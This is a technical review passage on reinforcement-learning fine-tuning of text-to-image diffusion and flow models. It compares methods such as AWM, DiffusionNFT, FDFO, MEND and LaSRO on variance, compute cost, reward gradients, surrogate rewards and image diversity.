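With ten equal sampling steps, the step from t = 0.5 ends at s = 0.4 and κ is 3.2. If the clean data were standard Gaussian, the clean target would have a variance of 2 per coordinate and the noisy target 5.2. With 40 steps, κ rises to 18. But the extra noise is uncorrelated between steps, so it partly averages out over a trajectory.

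The theorem leaves out the reward, but its conclusion still holds when the reward is included. Given x_t, the extra noise is independent of x_0. The reward depends only on x_0, so the noise carries no information about the reward, and multiplying the noise by the advantage only adds variance. AWM's target is the average of DDPO's target over all the intermediate states that lead from x_t to the same image.

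Xue, Ge and colleagues tested the theorem by pretraining small models on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64 with each kind of target. With the noisy targets, the model trained in the right direction but took much longer to reach the same image quality.

They then compared AWM with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX:

| Model and reward | Score reached | Flow-GRPO, GPU-hours | AWM, GPU-hours |
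|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.89 | 415.9 | 17.6 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.0 | 956.1 | 91.1 |
| FLUX, text rendering | 0.95 | 343.6 | 40.3 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 | 339.2 | 49.8 |

On GenEval, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 in an eighth of the GPU-hours. Lower variance explains only part of the speedup, because AWM also trains without guidance and at fewer noise levels per image. AWM still needs a KL penalty. Training could collapse with a penalty weight of 0.2, but it was stable and fast with weights between 0.4 and 1.

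Other groups have obtained lower GenEval scores with AWM. Bergmeister and colleagues reported 0.83 with fewer prompts per update, and Choi and colleagues reported 0.89 with the original number.

### DiffusionNFT: positive and negative images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, object to estimating likelihoods at all, because they argue that every approximation introduces systematic bias. Their method converts each raw reward R into a number between 0 and 1:

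r = ½ + ½ clip( (R − group mean)/Z, −1, 1 )

Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of all rewards. An image with r = 0.8 counts as 80% positive and 20% negative. Weighting the old model's images by r gives a positive distribution, and weighting them by 1 − r gives a negative one.

Pretraining on these two distributions would produce two velocities, v⁺ and v⁻. Zheng and colleagues prove that v⁺ − v_old and v_old − v⁻ point in the same direction at every noisy state, so moving towards the good images is the same improvement as moving away from the bad ones. They train a single network in this direction with the loss

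r |v_old + β(v_θ − v_old) − (ε − x_0)|² + (1 − r) |v_old − β(v_θ − v_old) − (ε − x_0)|²

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, show that this is equivalent to an ordinary regression of v_θ on the target

v_old + ((2r − 1)/β) [ (ε − x_0) − v_old ]

With β = 1, an image with r = 1 has its usual pretraining target. At r = ½ the target is v_old, so the image does not move the prediction away from v_old. At r = 0 the target is as far from v_old as the pretraining target is, but in the opposite direction.

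This form shows how similar DiffusionNFT is to AWM. Without clipping, 2r − 1 is the advantage divided by Z, so both methods first move the velocity along the advantage times [(ε − x_0) − v_old]. Any bias in this direction affects both methods, even though DiffusionNFT never computes a likelihood. They differ only in later updates, when DiffusionNFT keeps its target tied to v_old and AWM relies on the ratio and the KL penalty.

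DiffusionNFT scored 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 updates. In four direct comparisons, it was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time. A single model trained on five rewards for 1,700 updates scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 23.80 on PickScore. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative half of the loss, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

Stability also depends on the model that generates the images, whose parameters are a moving average of the trained model's. Training collapses if this model follows the trained model too closely, and learning becomes very slow if it lags too far behind.

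A model can score high on GenEval and still produce less varied images than it did before fine-tuning. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* compares models that score 0.95 or 0.96 on GenEval. Diversity, measured with DreamSim, fell from 0.405 before fine-tuning to 0.224 with Flow-GRPO and 0.151 with DiffusionNFT. In the GenEval comparison by Bergmeister and colleagues, DiffusionNFT lowered ImageReward on separate prompts from 0.82 to 0.30.

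### Varying the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler

AWM and DiffusionNFT both change several parts of Flow-GRPO at once, so their results don't identify which change makes training faster. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, varied three parts separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They compared four losses:

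- EPG is a policy gradient with the group's mean reward as the baseline and a KL penalty, but no clipping.
- PEPG adds a second KL penalty for moving away from the previous model.
- PAR trains the log of the likelihood ratio to match a scaled advantage, much as PRDP does with pairs of images.
- GRPO clips the ratio and divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

The likelihood came from either the step probabilities or the ELBO. The noisy sampler used 40 steps and the noise-free sampler used 10. Step probabilities require the noisy one. All the runs in this table used GenEval as the reward:

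| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Step probabilities | Noisy | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| EPG | Step probabilities | Noisy, with guidance | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| EPG | ELBO | Noisy | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| EPG | ELBO | Noise-free | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Noisy | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Noise-free | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | Noisy | 0.94 | 1.16 |
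| PAR | ELBO | Noise-free | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | Noise-free | 0.94 | 1.03 |

The final scores alone don't support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that the likelihood estimate matters much more than the loss. Only one pair of runs differs only in the likelihood estimate. Both runs use EPG with noisy sampling and no guidance, and the one using step probabilities scored slightly higher than the one using the ELBO (0.92 against 0.90). The ELBO run also needed gradient clipping to stay stable. With the ELBO and noisy sampling, changing the loss moved the score by as much as 0.06, but with noise-free sampling, all four losses scored within 0.02 of each other.

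The differences in training compute are stronger evidence. With the ELBO and noise-free sampling, PEPG reached 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours and PAR in 102, averaged over three runs each. Flow-GRPO took 423 GPU-hours, about 4.7 times as many as PEPG, and DiffusionNFT took about twice as many as PEPG. EPG with step probabilities used about 750 and reached only 0.93. These gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. But the EPG run differs from the PEPG runs in its loss and sampler as well as its likelihood estimate.

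### Prompts seen and GPU-hours

GPU-hours reflect both how much a method learns from each image and how much compute each image takes to generate. Choi and colleagues report that the ELBO made training 4.68 times faster than Flow-GRPO with noise-free sampling but only 1.24 times faster with noisy sampling. These factors appear to describe GPU-hours, although Choi and colleagues present them as savings in prompts. The ratio of 423 to 90 GPU-hours is 4.7, and they also found that the two samplers needed similar numbers of prompts.

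On that reading, most of the saving comes from sampling with fewer network evaluations per image, which the ELBO makes possible. The noisy runs took 40 evaluations and the noise-free runs took about 10. Flow-GRPO used 10 steps with guidance, or about 20 evaluations.

Flow-GRPO ran for 4,100 rounds, DiffusionNFT for 500 and PEPG for 360, with 48 prompts in each round. Flow-GRPO therefore used about 11 times as many prompts as PEPG, a larger gap than the 4.7-fold difference in GPU-hours. These counts cover the whole runs, so they only roughly indicate how many prompts each method needed to reach 0.95. When the reward is expensive, as with human judgement, the difference in prompts matters more than the difference in GPU-hours.

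By the same count, RAM is at least as efficient, since it needed 270 updates of the same size. GPU-hours are harder to compare between papers. The estimate of 3,500 GPU-hours for Flow-GRPO's GenEval run, based on a measurement by Bergmeister and colleagues, is about eight times the figure Choi and colleagues give.

Choi and colleagues describe an improvement from 0.24 to 0.95, but 0.24 is the pretrained model's score without guidance. With guidance, the pretrained model scores 0.63. They trained without guidance but used it when testing on GenEval, so their final scores should be compared with 0.63.

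### What a ratio of two bounds gets wrong

The ratio of two ELBO-based likelihoods is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ratio. The error depends on how the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood changes during training. If an update raises the log-likelihood of an image by 0.2 and shrinks the gap by 0.3, the ELBO rises by 0.5, and the estimated ratio is 1.65 while the true ratio is 1.22.

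Estimating the loss from a single noise level adds another error, because it makes the exponent noisy and the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. If the noise in the exponent is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 13% too large on average. There is a further error if the images come from the noise-free sampler, because the bound describes the model's noisy one.

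More accurate likelihoods cannot be the main reason these methods work. Choi and colleagues tested three weightings of the denoising loss, and only (1 − t)/t, which gives the actual bound on the likelihood, was unstable. This weight is 1 at t = 0.5 but 99 at t = 0.01, so nearly clean images dominate the loss. Giving all noise levels equal weight worked well, as did scaling the loss by the size of the model's error. Using one noise level per estimate worked about as well as using all of them. Zheng and colleagues also found that giving more weight to nearly clean images made training collapse.

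The update is better explained as a useful regression. At the start of each round, it corrects the velocity with the same value-gradient estimate as RAM. If v_old is exactly the average of ε − x_0 over the model's own images, the average correction is the covariance between the advantage and the velocity target. This covariance points towards the velocity that produces better images. The weight w(t) changes only how much each noise level counts.

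Under the same condition, the model's noisy sampler exactly reverses the forward process, so the gap is zero. Since the gap is never negative, its gradient is also zero there, and the ELBO has the same gradient as the log-likelihood. The bias therefore comes from how far the pretrained model departs from this ideal and how far training has moved the model since it generated the images.

### The consistency term

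Wan and colleagues examined what happens when the model departs from the ideal. Let e be the difference between the average of ε − x_0 over the model's own images and the velocity v_old that its sampler actually uses. DiffusionNFT's first update at a noisy state is then proportional to

2g + (2q − 1)e

Here g is the covariance between r and the velocity target, and it is the part useful for improving the reward. q is the average of r over the model's images that could have produced x_t. The second term is unrelated to improving the reward. It pulls the velocity towards the average for the model's own images where q is above ½, and pushes it away where q is below ½.

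This explains why DiffusionNFT needs both halves of its loss. At a state with q = 0.8, the positive half contributes 0.8e and the negative half −0.2e, which leaves 0.6e. In pure noise, q is ½ and the two terms cancel. As the image becomes clearer, q moves away from ½ and less of the unwanted term cancels. AWM's first update contains the same kind of term, with the average advantage in place of 2q − 1.

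The moving average keeps training stable because the loss pulls the model back towards the older velocity v_old. When Wan and colleagues kept the lagging model for generating images but removed v_old from the target, training still collapsed. Making two updates per batch without a moving average prevented collapse, but training was 15 times slower.

Their own method, DiffusionART, also needs only reward values. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between the rewards and the finished latents:

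(1/K) Σ_i (R_i − mean reward)(x_i − mean latent)

It rescales this covariance to a fixed size and moves the velocity in that direction at states the sampler actually visited. The target contains no ε − x_0, so the consistency term disappears. But every state for a prompt gets the same direction, which is exact only when the state is pure noise. A second update on each batch pulls the model back where it has moved too far.

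DiffusionART matched the efficiency of the strongest baseline on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so it does not change the ranking for images. On HunyuanVideo, however, with rewards for visual quality and motion, it reached DiffusionNFT's late-stage reward in a twelfth of the GPU-hours and ended with a mean reward 29% higher. Compared with a faster version of Flow-GRPO, the saving in GPU-hours was similar and the mean reward was 53% higher. These scores come from the reward models used in training, so the gains could partly reflect reward hacking.

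### Adding the reward gradient back

Regression on velocities can also use a reward's gradient without backpropagating through the sampler. *MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) does this by deciding separately for each image whether and how far to move it. Because it uses the reward's gradient, MEND requires a differentiable reward.

MEND generates 24 images per prompt and normally leaves the best quarter unchanged. For each of the others, it takes three steps of different lengths along the reward gradient, then decodes and scores the results. It accepts a step only if the gain in reward exceeds a penalty proportional to the square of the step's length. Gains above the level of the best quarter don't count. MEND then trains the network to shift its prediction by the accepted step at one stored state from late in sampling.

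Saini and colleagues compared MEND with ReFL and DiffusionNFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each method made 100 updates with 48 prompts and 24 images per prompt. Each row of the table shows separate runs trained on that row's reward.

| Training reward | No fine-tuning | DiffusionNFT | ReFL | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.58 | 23.43 | 23.92 | 24.03 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.207 | 0.336 | 0.358 | 0.360 |
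| ImageReward | −0.52 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 1.51 |
| CLIPScore | 0.239 | 0.298 | 0.308 | 0.314 |

MEND scored highest on every reward, and its PickScore run took only 10 GPU-hours. But the budget counts only generated images, not the up to three modified versions that MEND also scores for each image it tries to improve. On PickScore and HPSv2.1, MEND's lead over ReFL was much smaller than ReFL's lead over DiffusionNFT, so most of the benefit came from having a reward gradient at all. On ImageReward, however, DiffusionNFT clearly beat ReFL, even though DiffusionNFT used only reward values.

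Being selective about which images to move lowers the reward slightly. In a smaller experiment, MEND's full rule reached a PickScore of 23.10 with a diversity of 0.297. Moving every image below the cap raised PickScore to 23.45 but lowered diversity to 0.260.

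## A controlled test with finite differences: does the true reward gradient help?

Saini and colleagues' comparison of ReFL and DiffusionNFT can't isolate the effect of the reward gradient, because the two methods also differ in their losses and in the steps they train. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. Their method, FDFO, finds a training direction from reward values alone. For the test, they replaced that direction with the true reward gradient and kept the rest of the training system the same.

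### Two images from the same noise

FDFO treats the whole sampling run as a single action. For each prompt, it draws one starting noise and generates two images from it, adding a little fresh noise at each step so that the images differ slightly. It then computes the difference between the finished images and the difference between their rewards:

Δx = x′_0 − x_0

Δr = r(x′_0) − r(x_0)

The training direction is the product Δr Δx, where Δx points from x_0 to x′_0. Because Δr is negative when x′_0 has the lower reward, the product points from the worse image to the better one in either case. Training shifts the velocity in that direction at every step of both trajectories. With 40 steps, a pair provides 80 states to train on. Each state needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and no gradient passes from one step to another.

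Before training, FDFO divides Δx by its mean squared value, so that the product of Δr and Δx becomes a finite difference, the change in reward per unit of distance. Without this division, the product would depend on how far apart the images are. If the reward is linear, doubling the distance between two images along the same line doubles both Δr and Δx, which quadruples their product even though the slope of the reward is the same.

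The method also limits each update. It has no step probabilities from which to compute PPO's ratio, so it computes a substitute from how far the velocity has moved towards its target, and penalises the squared distance of this substitute from 1. Each epoch has 864 images (two for each of 432 prompts) and four updates.

With steps of finite length, the noise that Flow-GRPO's sampler removes doesn't quite match the fresh noise it adds, and the errors build up. FDFO's new sampler steps past its target to a slightly lower noise level, then adds the exact amount of noise needed to return to the target. At t = 0.5, where the noise in the state has a standard deviation of 0.5, the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.035. Flow-GRPO's default would add about three times as much with 40 equal steps.

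### Why the product behaves like a gradient

McAllister and colleagues analyse a simplified version that perturbs a single intermediate state x_t with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation s, then finishes both images without further noise. Let J be the Jacobian of the remaining steps taken together, and g the gradient of the reward at the finished image. For a small perturbation,

Δx ≈ Jε

Δr ≈ g · Jε

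The average of εεᵀ is s² times the identity matrix, so the average of the product is

E[Δr Δx] ≈ s² J Jᵀ g

Full backpropagation from the finished image to x_t would give Jᵀg. On average, the product therefore equals that gradient multiplied by J, up to the factor s², and computing it does not require differentiating the reward or the sampler. If the reward has jumps, g does not exist everywhere, but the result still holds with the gradient of a smoothed reward, averaged over images close to x_0. The zeroth-order estimates in RLR perturb the network's parameters instead.

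The extra J could point the update the wrong way. If u = Jᵀg, moving x_t along Ju raises the reward only if u · Ju is positive, which means J can stretch u but must turn it by less than 90°. McAllister and colleagues give two reasons to expect J to meet this condition. First, the small steps of an ideal flow stretch or shrink the state without rotating it, and the directions of stretching change only gradually from step to step. Second, the whole map from noise to images is usually close to an optimal-transport map, which moves the noise to the images with the least total squared distance and always satisfies the condition.

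Neither reason is a proof, because successive stretches can together turn a vector by more than 90°. In the plane, a sevenfold stretch along a line 60° to one side of u's original direction turns u by less than 90°, and so does the same stretch along a line 60° to the other side. Applied one after the other, they turn u by about 94°. The risk is greatest early in sampling, when many steps remain. The first-order expansion can also fail then, for example if a small change in the noise switches the image from one composition to another.

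*DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) extended the idea from pairs to larger sets of images, using a regression to find the direction in which the reward rises. As a test, Wang and Pang passed these directions back through a ten-step sampler and compared the results with the originals. The median cosine between the two was 0.18 at the first step, 0.79 at the eighth and 1 at the last two. A positive cosine means that a direction meets the condition, so the typical direction met it, though at the first step it had turned by about 80°.

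Comparing finished images also makes the estimate less noisy. Flow-GRPO multiplies the advantage by the noise the sampler drew, and later steps erase much of that noise before it can affect the image. If the remaining steps keep only 1,000 of the 16,384 directions in the earlier Gaussian example, using the change in the finished image lowers the ratio of variance to squared signal from 16,385 to 1,001.

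Wang and Pang found a difference of this kind in a trained model. They computed the exact gradient of PickScore through the noise-free sampler and compared it with two regression estimates from the same perturbations. The estimate based on changes in the finished image had an average cosine of 0.107 with the exact gradient, while the estimate based on changes in the noisy state averaged 0.009. Both are nearly perpendicular to the exact gradient, but the first points toward higher reward far more consistently.

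### Swapping in the true gradient

For the main test, McAllister and colleagues fine-tuned low-rank adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 40 sampling steps. They turned off guidance and the KL penalty because both can hide differences between algorithms.

The reward was PickScore plus a tenth of a score from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Qwen2.5-VL is prompted with the image and asked whether it matches the caption. The score is 100 times a probability computed from how strongly the model's output favors "Yes" over "No". Unlike the LLaVA reward in DDPO, this score comes directly from the network's outputs, so the whole reward is differentiable, as the test requires.

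McAllister and colleagues measured the outcome with a score separate from the reward: the alignment score from *OneIG-Bench* (2025), which measures how well images match their prompts. The benchmark also covers other abilities of image models, including text rendering and reasoning. They computed the alignment score from four images for each of 1,120 prompts and multiplied it by 100. On the same scale, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists 85.1 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at its high setting and 88.2 for Qwen-Image.

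| Version | After 200 epochs | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| + new sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| + finite differences | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| + same starting noise within each group | 81.11 | 83.95 |
| + more prompts per epoch (full FDFO) | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| FDFO, one of the two trajectories noise-free | 79.76 | 84.02 |
| FDFO, PPO clipping | 81.99 | 83.91 |
| FDFO, Δx not normalised | 79.74 | 80.78 |
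| FDFO, true reward gradient | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| FDFO, true gradient backpropagated through the sampler | 66.69 | 68.78 |

Scores were 0.66 and 0.52 points lower with the true reward gradient than with Δr Δx. Changing the type of clipping had an effect of similar size, and the table does not report variation between runs, so the two directions are best regarded as equally good for this reward.

Backpropagating the same gradient through the sampling steps, as the chain rule requires, lowered the score by about 15 points. The version that scored higher skips the Jacobians and applies the gradient at the finished image unchanged to every step, which gives a biased estimate of how the parameters affect the reward. Both runs differentiated the same reward model, so the problem came from backpropagating through the sampler.

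Exploding gradients are one possible cause, as in Clark and colleagues' runs with 50 steps. To separate the gradient's length from its direction, Wang and Pang passed their regression directions back through the sampler, then rescaled each one to its original length. After 69 updates, PickScore reached 23.18, compared with 23.48 when they applied the directions unchanged. From update 20 on, the gap was between 0.26 and 0.49, while two runs with different random seeds differed by at most 0.14. Each update with backpropagation also took 2.1 times as much computation.

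The Jacobians therefore seem to spoil the gradient's direction as well as its length. But this test used estimated directions, and low numerical precision distorted the backpropagated ones at the earliest steps. The damage was also much milder than in McAllister and colleagues' run, perhaps because the chain had 10 steps instead of 40 and rescaling kept the gradients from exploding.

A little coupling between steps can still help. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the single Jacobian in one of their methods on FLUX.1-dev, the reward was highest at an intermediate strength.

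### How far the result reaches

The ablation did not test truncated backpropagation, such as DRaFT-1 or ReFL, so the failure of the 40-step chain is not evidence against truncation. On the same base model, Wang and colleagues raised HPSv2.1 from 0.288 to 0.387 with ReFL and to 0.382 with DRaFT-LV. Their own variant without Jacobians, which resembles FDFO with the true reward gradient, reached 0.394.

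McAllister and colleagues did include ReFL in a separate comparison on PickScore, where FDFO scored highest, with 23.76 after 400,000 images. However, they had to estimate the number of images for ReFL from its number of training steps.

The ablation also doesn't test the main advantage of a reward gradient, that it needs few images. Every FDFO variant trained on hundreds of images per epoch. Averaging over that many may already have removed most of the noise from the finite differences, leaving little for a more accurate gradient to improve. Wang and colleagues trained their variant without Jacobians for 250 updates with a batch size of 64, or about 16,000 images. Its PickScore rose from 22.50 to 23.41, even though it was trained on HPSv2.1. The numbers of images are not directly comparable, because the test prompts, guidance and trainable weights all differed from those in McAllister and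 colleagues' experiments. But the difference in the number of images is large enough that the two gradients should be compared again with much smaller batches.

The table also doesn't show the training reward. A true gradient could have raised the reward faster without improving alignment, if some of the increase came from reward hacking. All ten rows use the same base model, the same combined reward and 40 sampling steps.

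Between Flow-GRPO and FDFO, the new sampler added 5.7 points at 200 epochs and finite differences added another 5.4. The sampler raised the highest score by 3.4 points, and finite differences raised it by only 0.1. Finite differences therefore made learning faster, while most of the gain in the highest score came from more accurate sampling.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that FDFO suits both differentiable and non-differentiable rewards, but their automatic rewards were all smooth. Rule-based rewards are harder for it because two nearly identical images often get the same score. If the reward depends on the number of apples, for example, both images usually contain the same number, so Δr is zero and the pair provides no training signal. Wang and Pang ran into this problem with their own method on GenEval. With very small perturbations, the score collapsed to about 0.30 by update 40,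 whereas with images from independent starting noises it reached 0.92 in 28 GPU-hours. On PickScore the order reversed. After 112 GPU-hours, small perturbations had reached 23.78 and independent noises 23.18. Similar images keep the first-order approximation accurate, but a reward that changes in jumps needs images different enough to get different scores.

### Speed, diversity and grid patterns

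FDFO reached a chosen level of the combined reward 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO when both used 40 sampling steps, and 5 times faster when both used 10. These factors appear to refer to actual running time, and part of the difference comes from software overhead. The official Flow-GRPO code took 75% to 87% longer per epoch than its network evaluations required, while the FDFO code took 2% to 9% longer. Without this overhead, the factors would be about 11 and 3. An epoch would then take almost the same time with either method, so the remaining advantage comes from FDFO learning more per epoch.

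The lead was smallest on PickScore, which Flow-GRPO also learned well, and larger on the vision-language score. An outside test on PickScore, in which Wang and Pang ran the official code on their own hardware, was less favourable to FDFO. It needed 109.3 GPU-hours to reach a score of 23.20, compared with 29.7 for DiffusionNFT and 14.3 for Wang and Pang's own method. FDFO's default of 40 sampling steps takes about 3.6 times as much computation per epoch as 10 steps, which could explain much of the gap if Wang and Pang kept that setting.

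Training on every reward reduced diversity, fastest with PickScore and slowest with the vision-language score. FDFO lost diversity in fewer epochs than Flow-GRPO because its reward rose faster, but at the same reward the two methods had lost about the same amount. Image quality peaked at around 200 epochs, and longer training oversaturated the colours. A KL penalty preserved more diversity but reduced the gain in alignment, and this trade-off was similar for both methods.

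The methods did differ in the side effects of long training. After roughly 500 epochs, Flow-GRPO began to produce grid-like patterns, which appeared in images for almost all prompts at the affected epochs. Images had vertical stripes at epoch 600 and strong horizontal stripes at epoch 830, but the horizontal stripes were gone by epoch 835. The style also changed abruptly, and images looked like simple cartoons at epochs 670 and 1,000. McAllister and colleagues never saw the grid patterns with FDFO, even after equally long training.

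They attribute the changes in style to noise in Flow-GRPO's updates. This fits the Gaussian example. The reward can't correct changes in directions that don't affect it, so those changes accumulate as random drift in the model. The patterns come and go, which suggests that the combined reward penalises them only weakly. High variance can therefore harm the images as well as slow training. But these Flow-GRPO runs had no KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues found important for image quality, and McAllister and colleagues picked the published examples to show severe cases.

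### Four hours of human choices

FDFO needs only the difference between two rewards, so a person can supply it by choosing the better image. One of the researchers did this for about four hours, judging 3,200 pairs that the model generated as it trained. Each pair took about 4.5 seconds on average, including any time spent waiting for the model. Training ran for 50 rounds, averaging 64 pairs each, and used prompts from HPD v2 but no reward model or earlier preference data.

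The published results are sample images from successive rounds, for prompts such as a cat floating inside the International Space Station. They show that the training loop can run on live choices, but McAllister and colleagues report no scores for this run and no ratings from other people, so we can't tell how much the model improved. The only judge was one of the method's developers, so the model may have learned one person's taste.

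McAllister and colleagues say that four hours would have been far too short for methods like Flow-GRPO, but they didn't test such a method on the same choices. Their automatic runs used 432 pairs per epoch, so 3,200 pairs would have been enough for only about seven epochs, while the ablation measured alignment after 200 epochs. Whether so few choices can produce a measurable gain is still untested. A blind comparison of the trained and original models on new prompts, with several raters, would be a simple test.

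## Learned substitutes for the reward in few-step models

FDFO measures a slope from each pair of images and then discards the pair. A developer can instead collect the images and their rewards, train a differentiable network, called a surrogate, to predict the reward, and follow the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate interpolates between scored examples, which gives a non-differentiable reward a usable slope. For example, a surrogate trained on many images with three apples and many with four will probably give an intermediate score to an image whose fourth apple is half formed. Its gradient then points towards completing the apple, even though the count is still three.

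A preference model is already a surrogate, because it predicts human choices, which have no gradient. The experiments that backpropagated ImageReward, HPSv2 or PickScore therefore all used a surrogate's gradient. Those models stayed fixed during fine-tuning, since asking people about every new batch of images would be slow and expensive. When the reward is a program, it can score new images quickly and at little expense, so the developer can keep retraining the surrogate during fine-tuning. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* describes the usual loop. The developer scores an initial set of images, fits the surrogate to those scores, and fine-tunes the diffusion model on the surrogate for several updates. The developer then scores some of the new images with the true reward, adds them to the data and retrains the surrogate.

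### Accurate values and wrong slopes

A surrogate can predict rewards accurately and still have the wrong slope. Let the true reward be r = x for x between 0 and 1, and let the surrogate be

r̂ = x − 0.02 sin(100x)

The surrogate and the true reward never differ by more than 0.02, but at x = 0 the true slope is 1 and the surrogate's is −1. The surrogate slopes the wrong way at about a third of all points, and gradient ascent with small steps gets stuck after moving at most 0.042. Testing the surrogate on pairs of points would hardly reveal the problem, because the surrogate correctly ranks any two points more than 0.04 apart. By contrast, a surrogate equal to x + 10 has exactly the right slope even though its values are very inaccurate.

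*Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends fitting gradients rather than values. It cites a 2025 result that the gap between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient bounds optimisation performance. On a test function with four variables, compared with the thousands in an image latent, it found that the gradient error grew significantly as the number of training examples fell.

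A black-box reward provides no gradients to fit, but differences in its value between nearby points contain the same information. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) bases its training loss on the fact that the difference in value between two points equals the gradient integrated along a path between them. It also notes that a surrogate trained on a limited dataset often cannot be accurate everywhere.

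Fine-tuning makes this worse because it favours images that the surrogate scores highly, including those it overrates, and moves the model away from the images on which the developer fitted the surrogate. This happened in the black-box experiment with SQDF, where backpropagation through a learned aesthetic score raised that score at the expense of ImageReward.

In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran HPSv3, a preference model used as a reward, on generated videos with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The score, typically between 6 and 10, changed by only about 0.003, but the gradient's direction changed substantially. They used 32 bits because their methods rely on that direction.

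Even then, 250 rounds of training with ReFL lowered the average HPSv3 score from 6.42 to 6.39, and a related reward-gradient method lowered it to 6.30. Four of the five methods that used only reward values raised it. To save memory, Lin and colleagues computed the gradient from video frames that they decoded one at a time, without the preceding frames that the decoder normally uses. This approximation is a plausible cause of the lower scores, but no experiment isolated it.

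### Why few steps make training harder

Developers have used surrogates mainly for few-step models, which are distilled to produce in one to four steps what a teacher model produces in dozens. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-step consistency model, which predicts a clean latent from pure noise, adds noise to return to the middle of the denoising process, and predicts a clean latent again.

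A policy gradient uses the noise that the sampler adds during sampling, and the two-step sampler here adds noise only once. The starting noise also changes the image, but the policy gradient has no term for it. The second step adds no noise and so has no probability density, which means the policy gradient omits that step's direct effect on the image. This omission matters little for one step in 50, but it leaves out half of a two-step process.

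Jia and colleagues also argue that long steps make the reward too steep a function of the latent for policy gradients. They perturbed the latent slightly before the second step and measured the effect on the final ImageReward. The reward changed more per unit of perturbation when the step started from a higher noise level. This argument is weaker than the other two, because the variance of the score-function estimator depends on the size of the rewards rather than their slopes. Steepness can still reduce the signal if the reward rises and falls within the range of the added noise, but it should also be a problem for methods that differentiate the sampler.

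The difficulty with denoising-loss methods is that they can undo a few-step model's distillation and blur its images. The ordinary denoising loss trains the network to predict the average of all the clean images that a noisy latent could become, and this average is blurry. A sampler with many steps moves only a little way towards it before predicting again, but a few-step model has to jump most of the way at once.

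### LaSRO: a surrogate for two-step models

Jia and colleagues' method, LaSRO, trains a surrogate that scores latents directly, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the image decoder. The surrogate combines part of a pretrained diffusion model with a small prediction head. Versions built on CLIP or BLIP, another vision-language network, did not work as well.

The surrogate learns from comparisons. For each prompt, the generator produces several latents, and the true reward identifies a winner w and a loser l. Training minimises

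−log sigmoid( R̂(w) − R̂(l) )

where R̂ is the surrogate's score and the sigmoid function turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. For rewards that take few distinct values, LaSRO generates six candidates per prompt, which makes it more likely that the winner and loser have different rewards.

In a pretraining stage, the generator stays fixed while the surrogate learns from its first-step and second-step outputs. With ImageReward as the target, this took about 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Fine-tuning then alternates between two updates:

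- The generator update raises the surrogate's scores for the outputs of both steps. It also includes the original distillation loss, which limits drift, and a cap that stops very high scores from contributing a gradient.
- The surrogate update trains on winners and losers among the generator's latest outputs.

Jia and colleagues made one surrogate update per generator update when the reward was ImageReward. They made 20 surrogate updates for every 10 generator updates when the reward was based on yes-or-no questions about objects in the image, and 50 for every 10 when it compared an automatic caption with the prompt.

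The table shows results for a latent consistency model on prompts outside the training distribution. ImageReward is differentiable, but all methods used only its value.

| Method | Steps | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1 | 0.609 |
| No fine-tuning | 2 | 0.781 |
| RLCM, a version of DDPO | 2 | 0.830 |
| PSO, a version of DPO | 2 | 0.821 |
| GORS-LCM, which trains on the best of six images | 2 | 0.836 |
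| LaSRO | 1 | 0.946 |
| LaSRO | 2 | 0.998 |

With two steps, LaSRO raised the score about four times as much as the best alternative. It also raised the two-step score of SDXL-Turbo, which uses a different kind of distillation, from 0.839 to 0.957. These comparisons don't control for the number of reward queries, and LaSRO used additional queries in pretraining. On the question-based and caption-based rewards, which really are non-differentiable, LaSRO beat GORS-LCM, while RLCM and PSO were too unstable to compare.

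To limit reward hacking, Jia and colleagues chose the saved model with the lowest FID, a measure of how far the generated images are from a reference collection, so the table doesn't show the highest ImageReward each method reached. Across saved models, LaSRO had a better balance between FID and ImageReward than the other methods.

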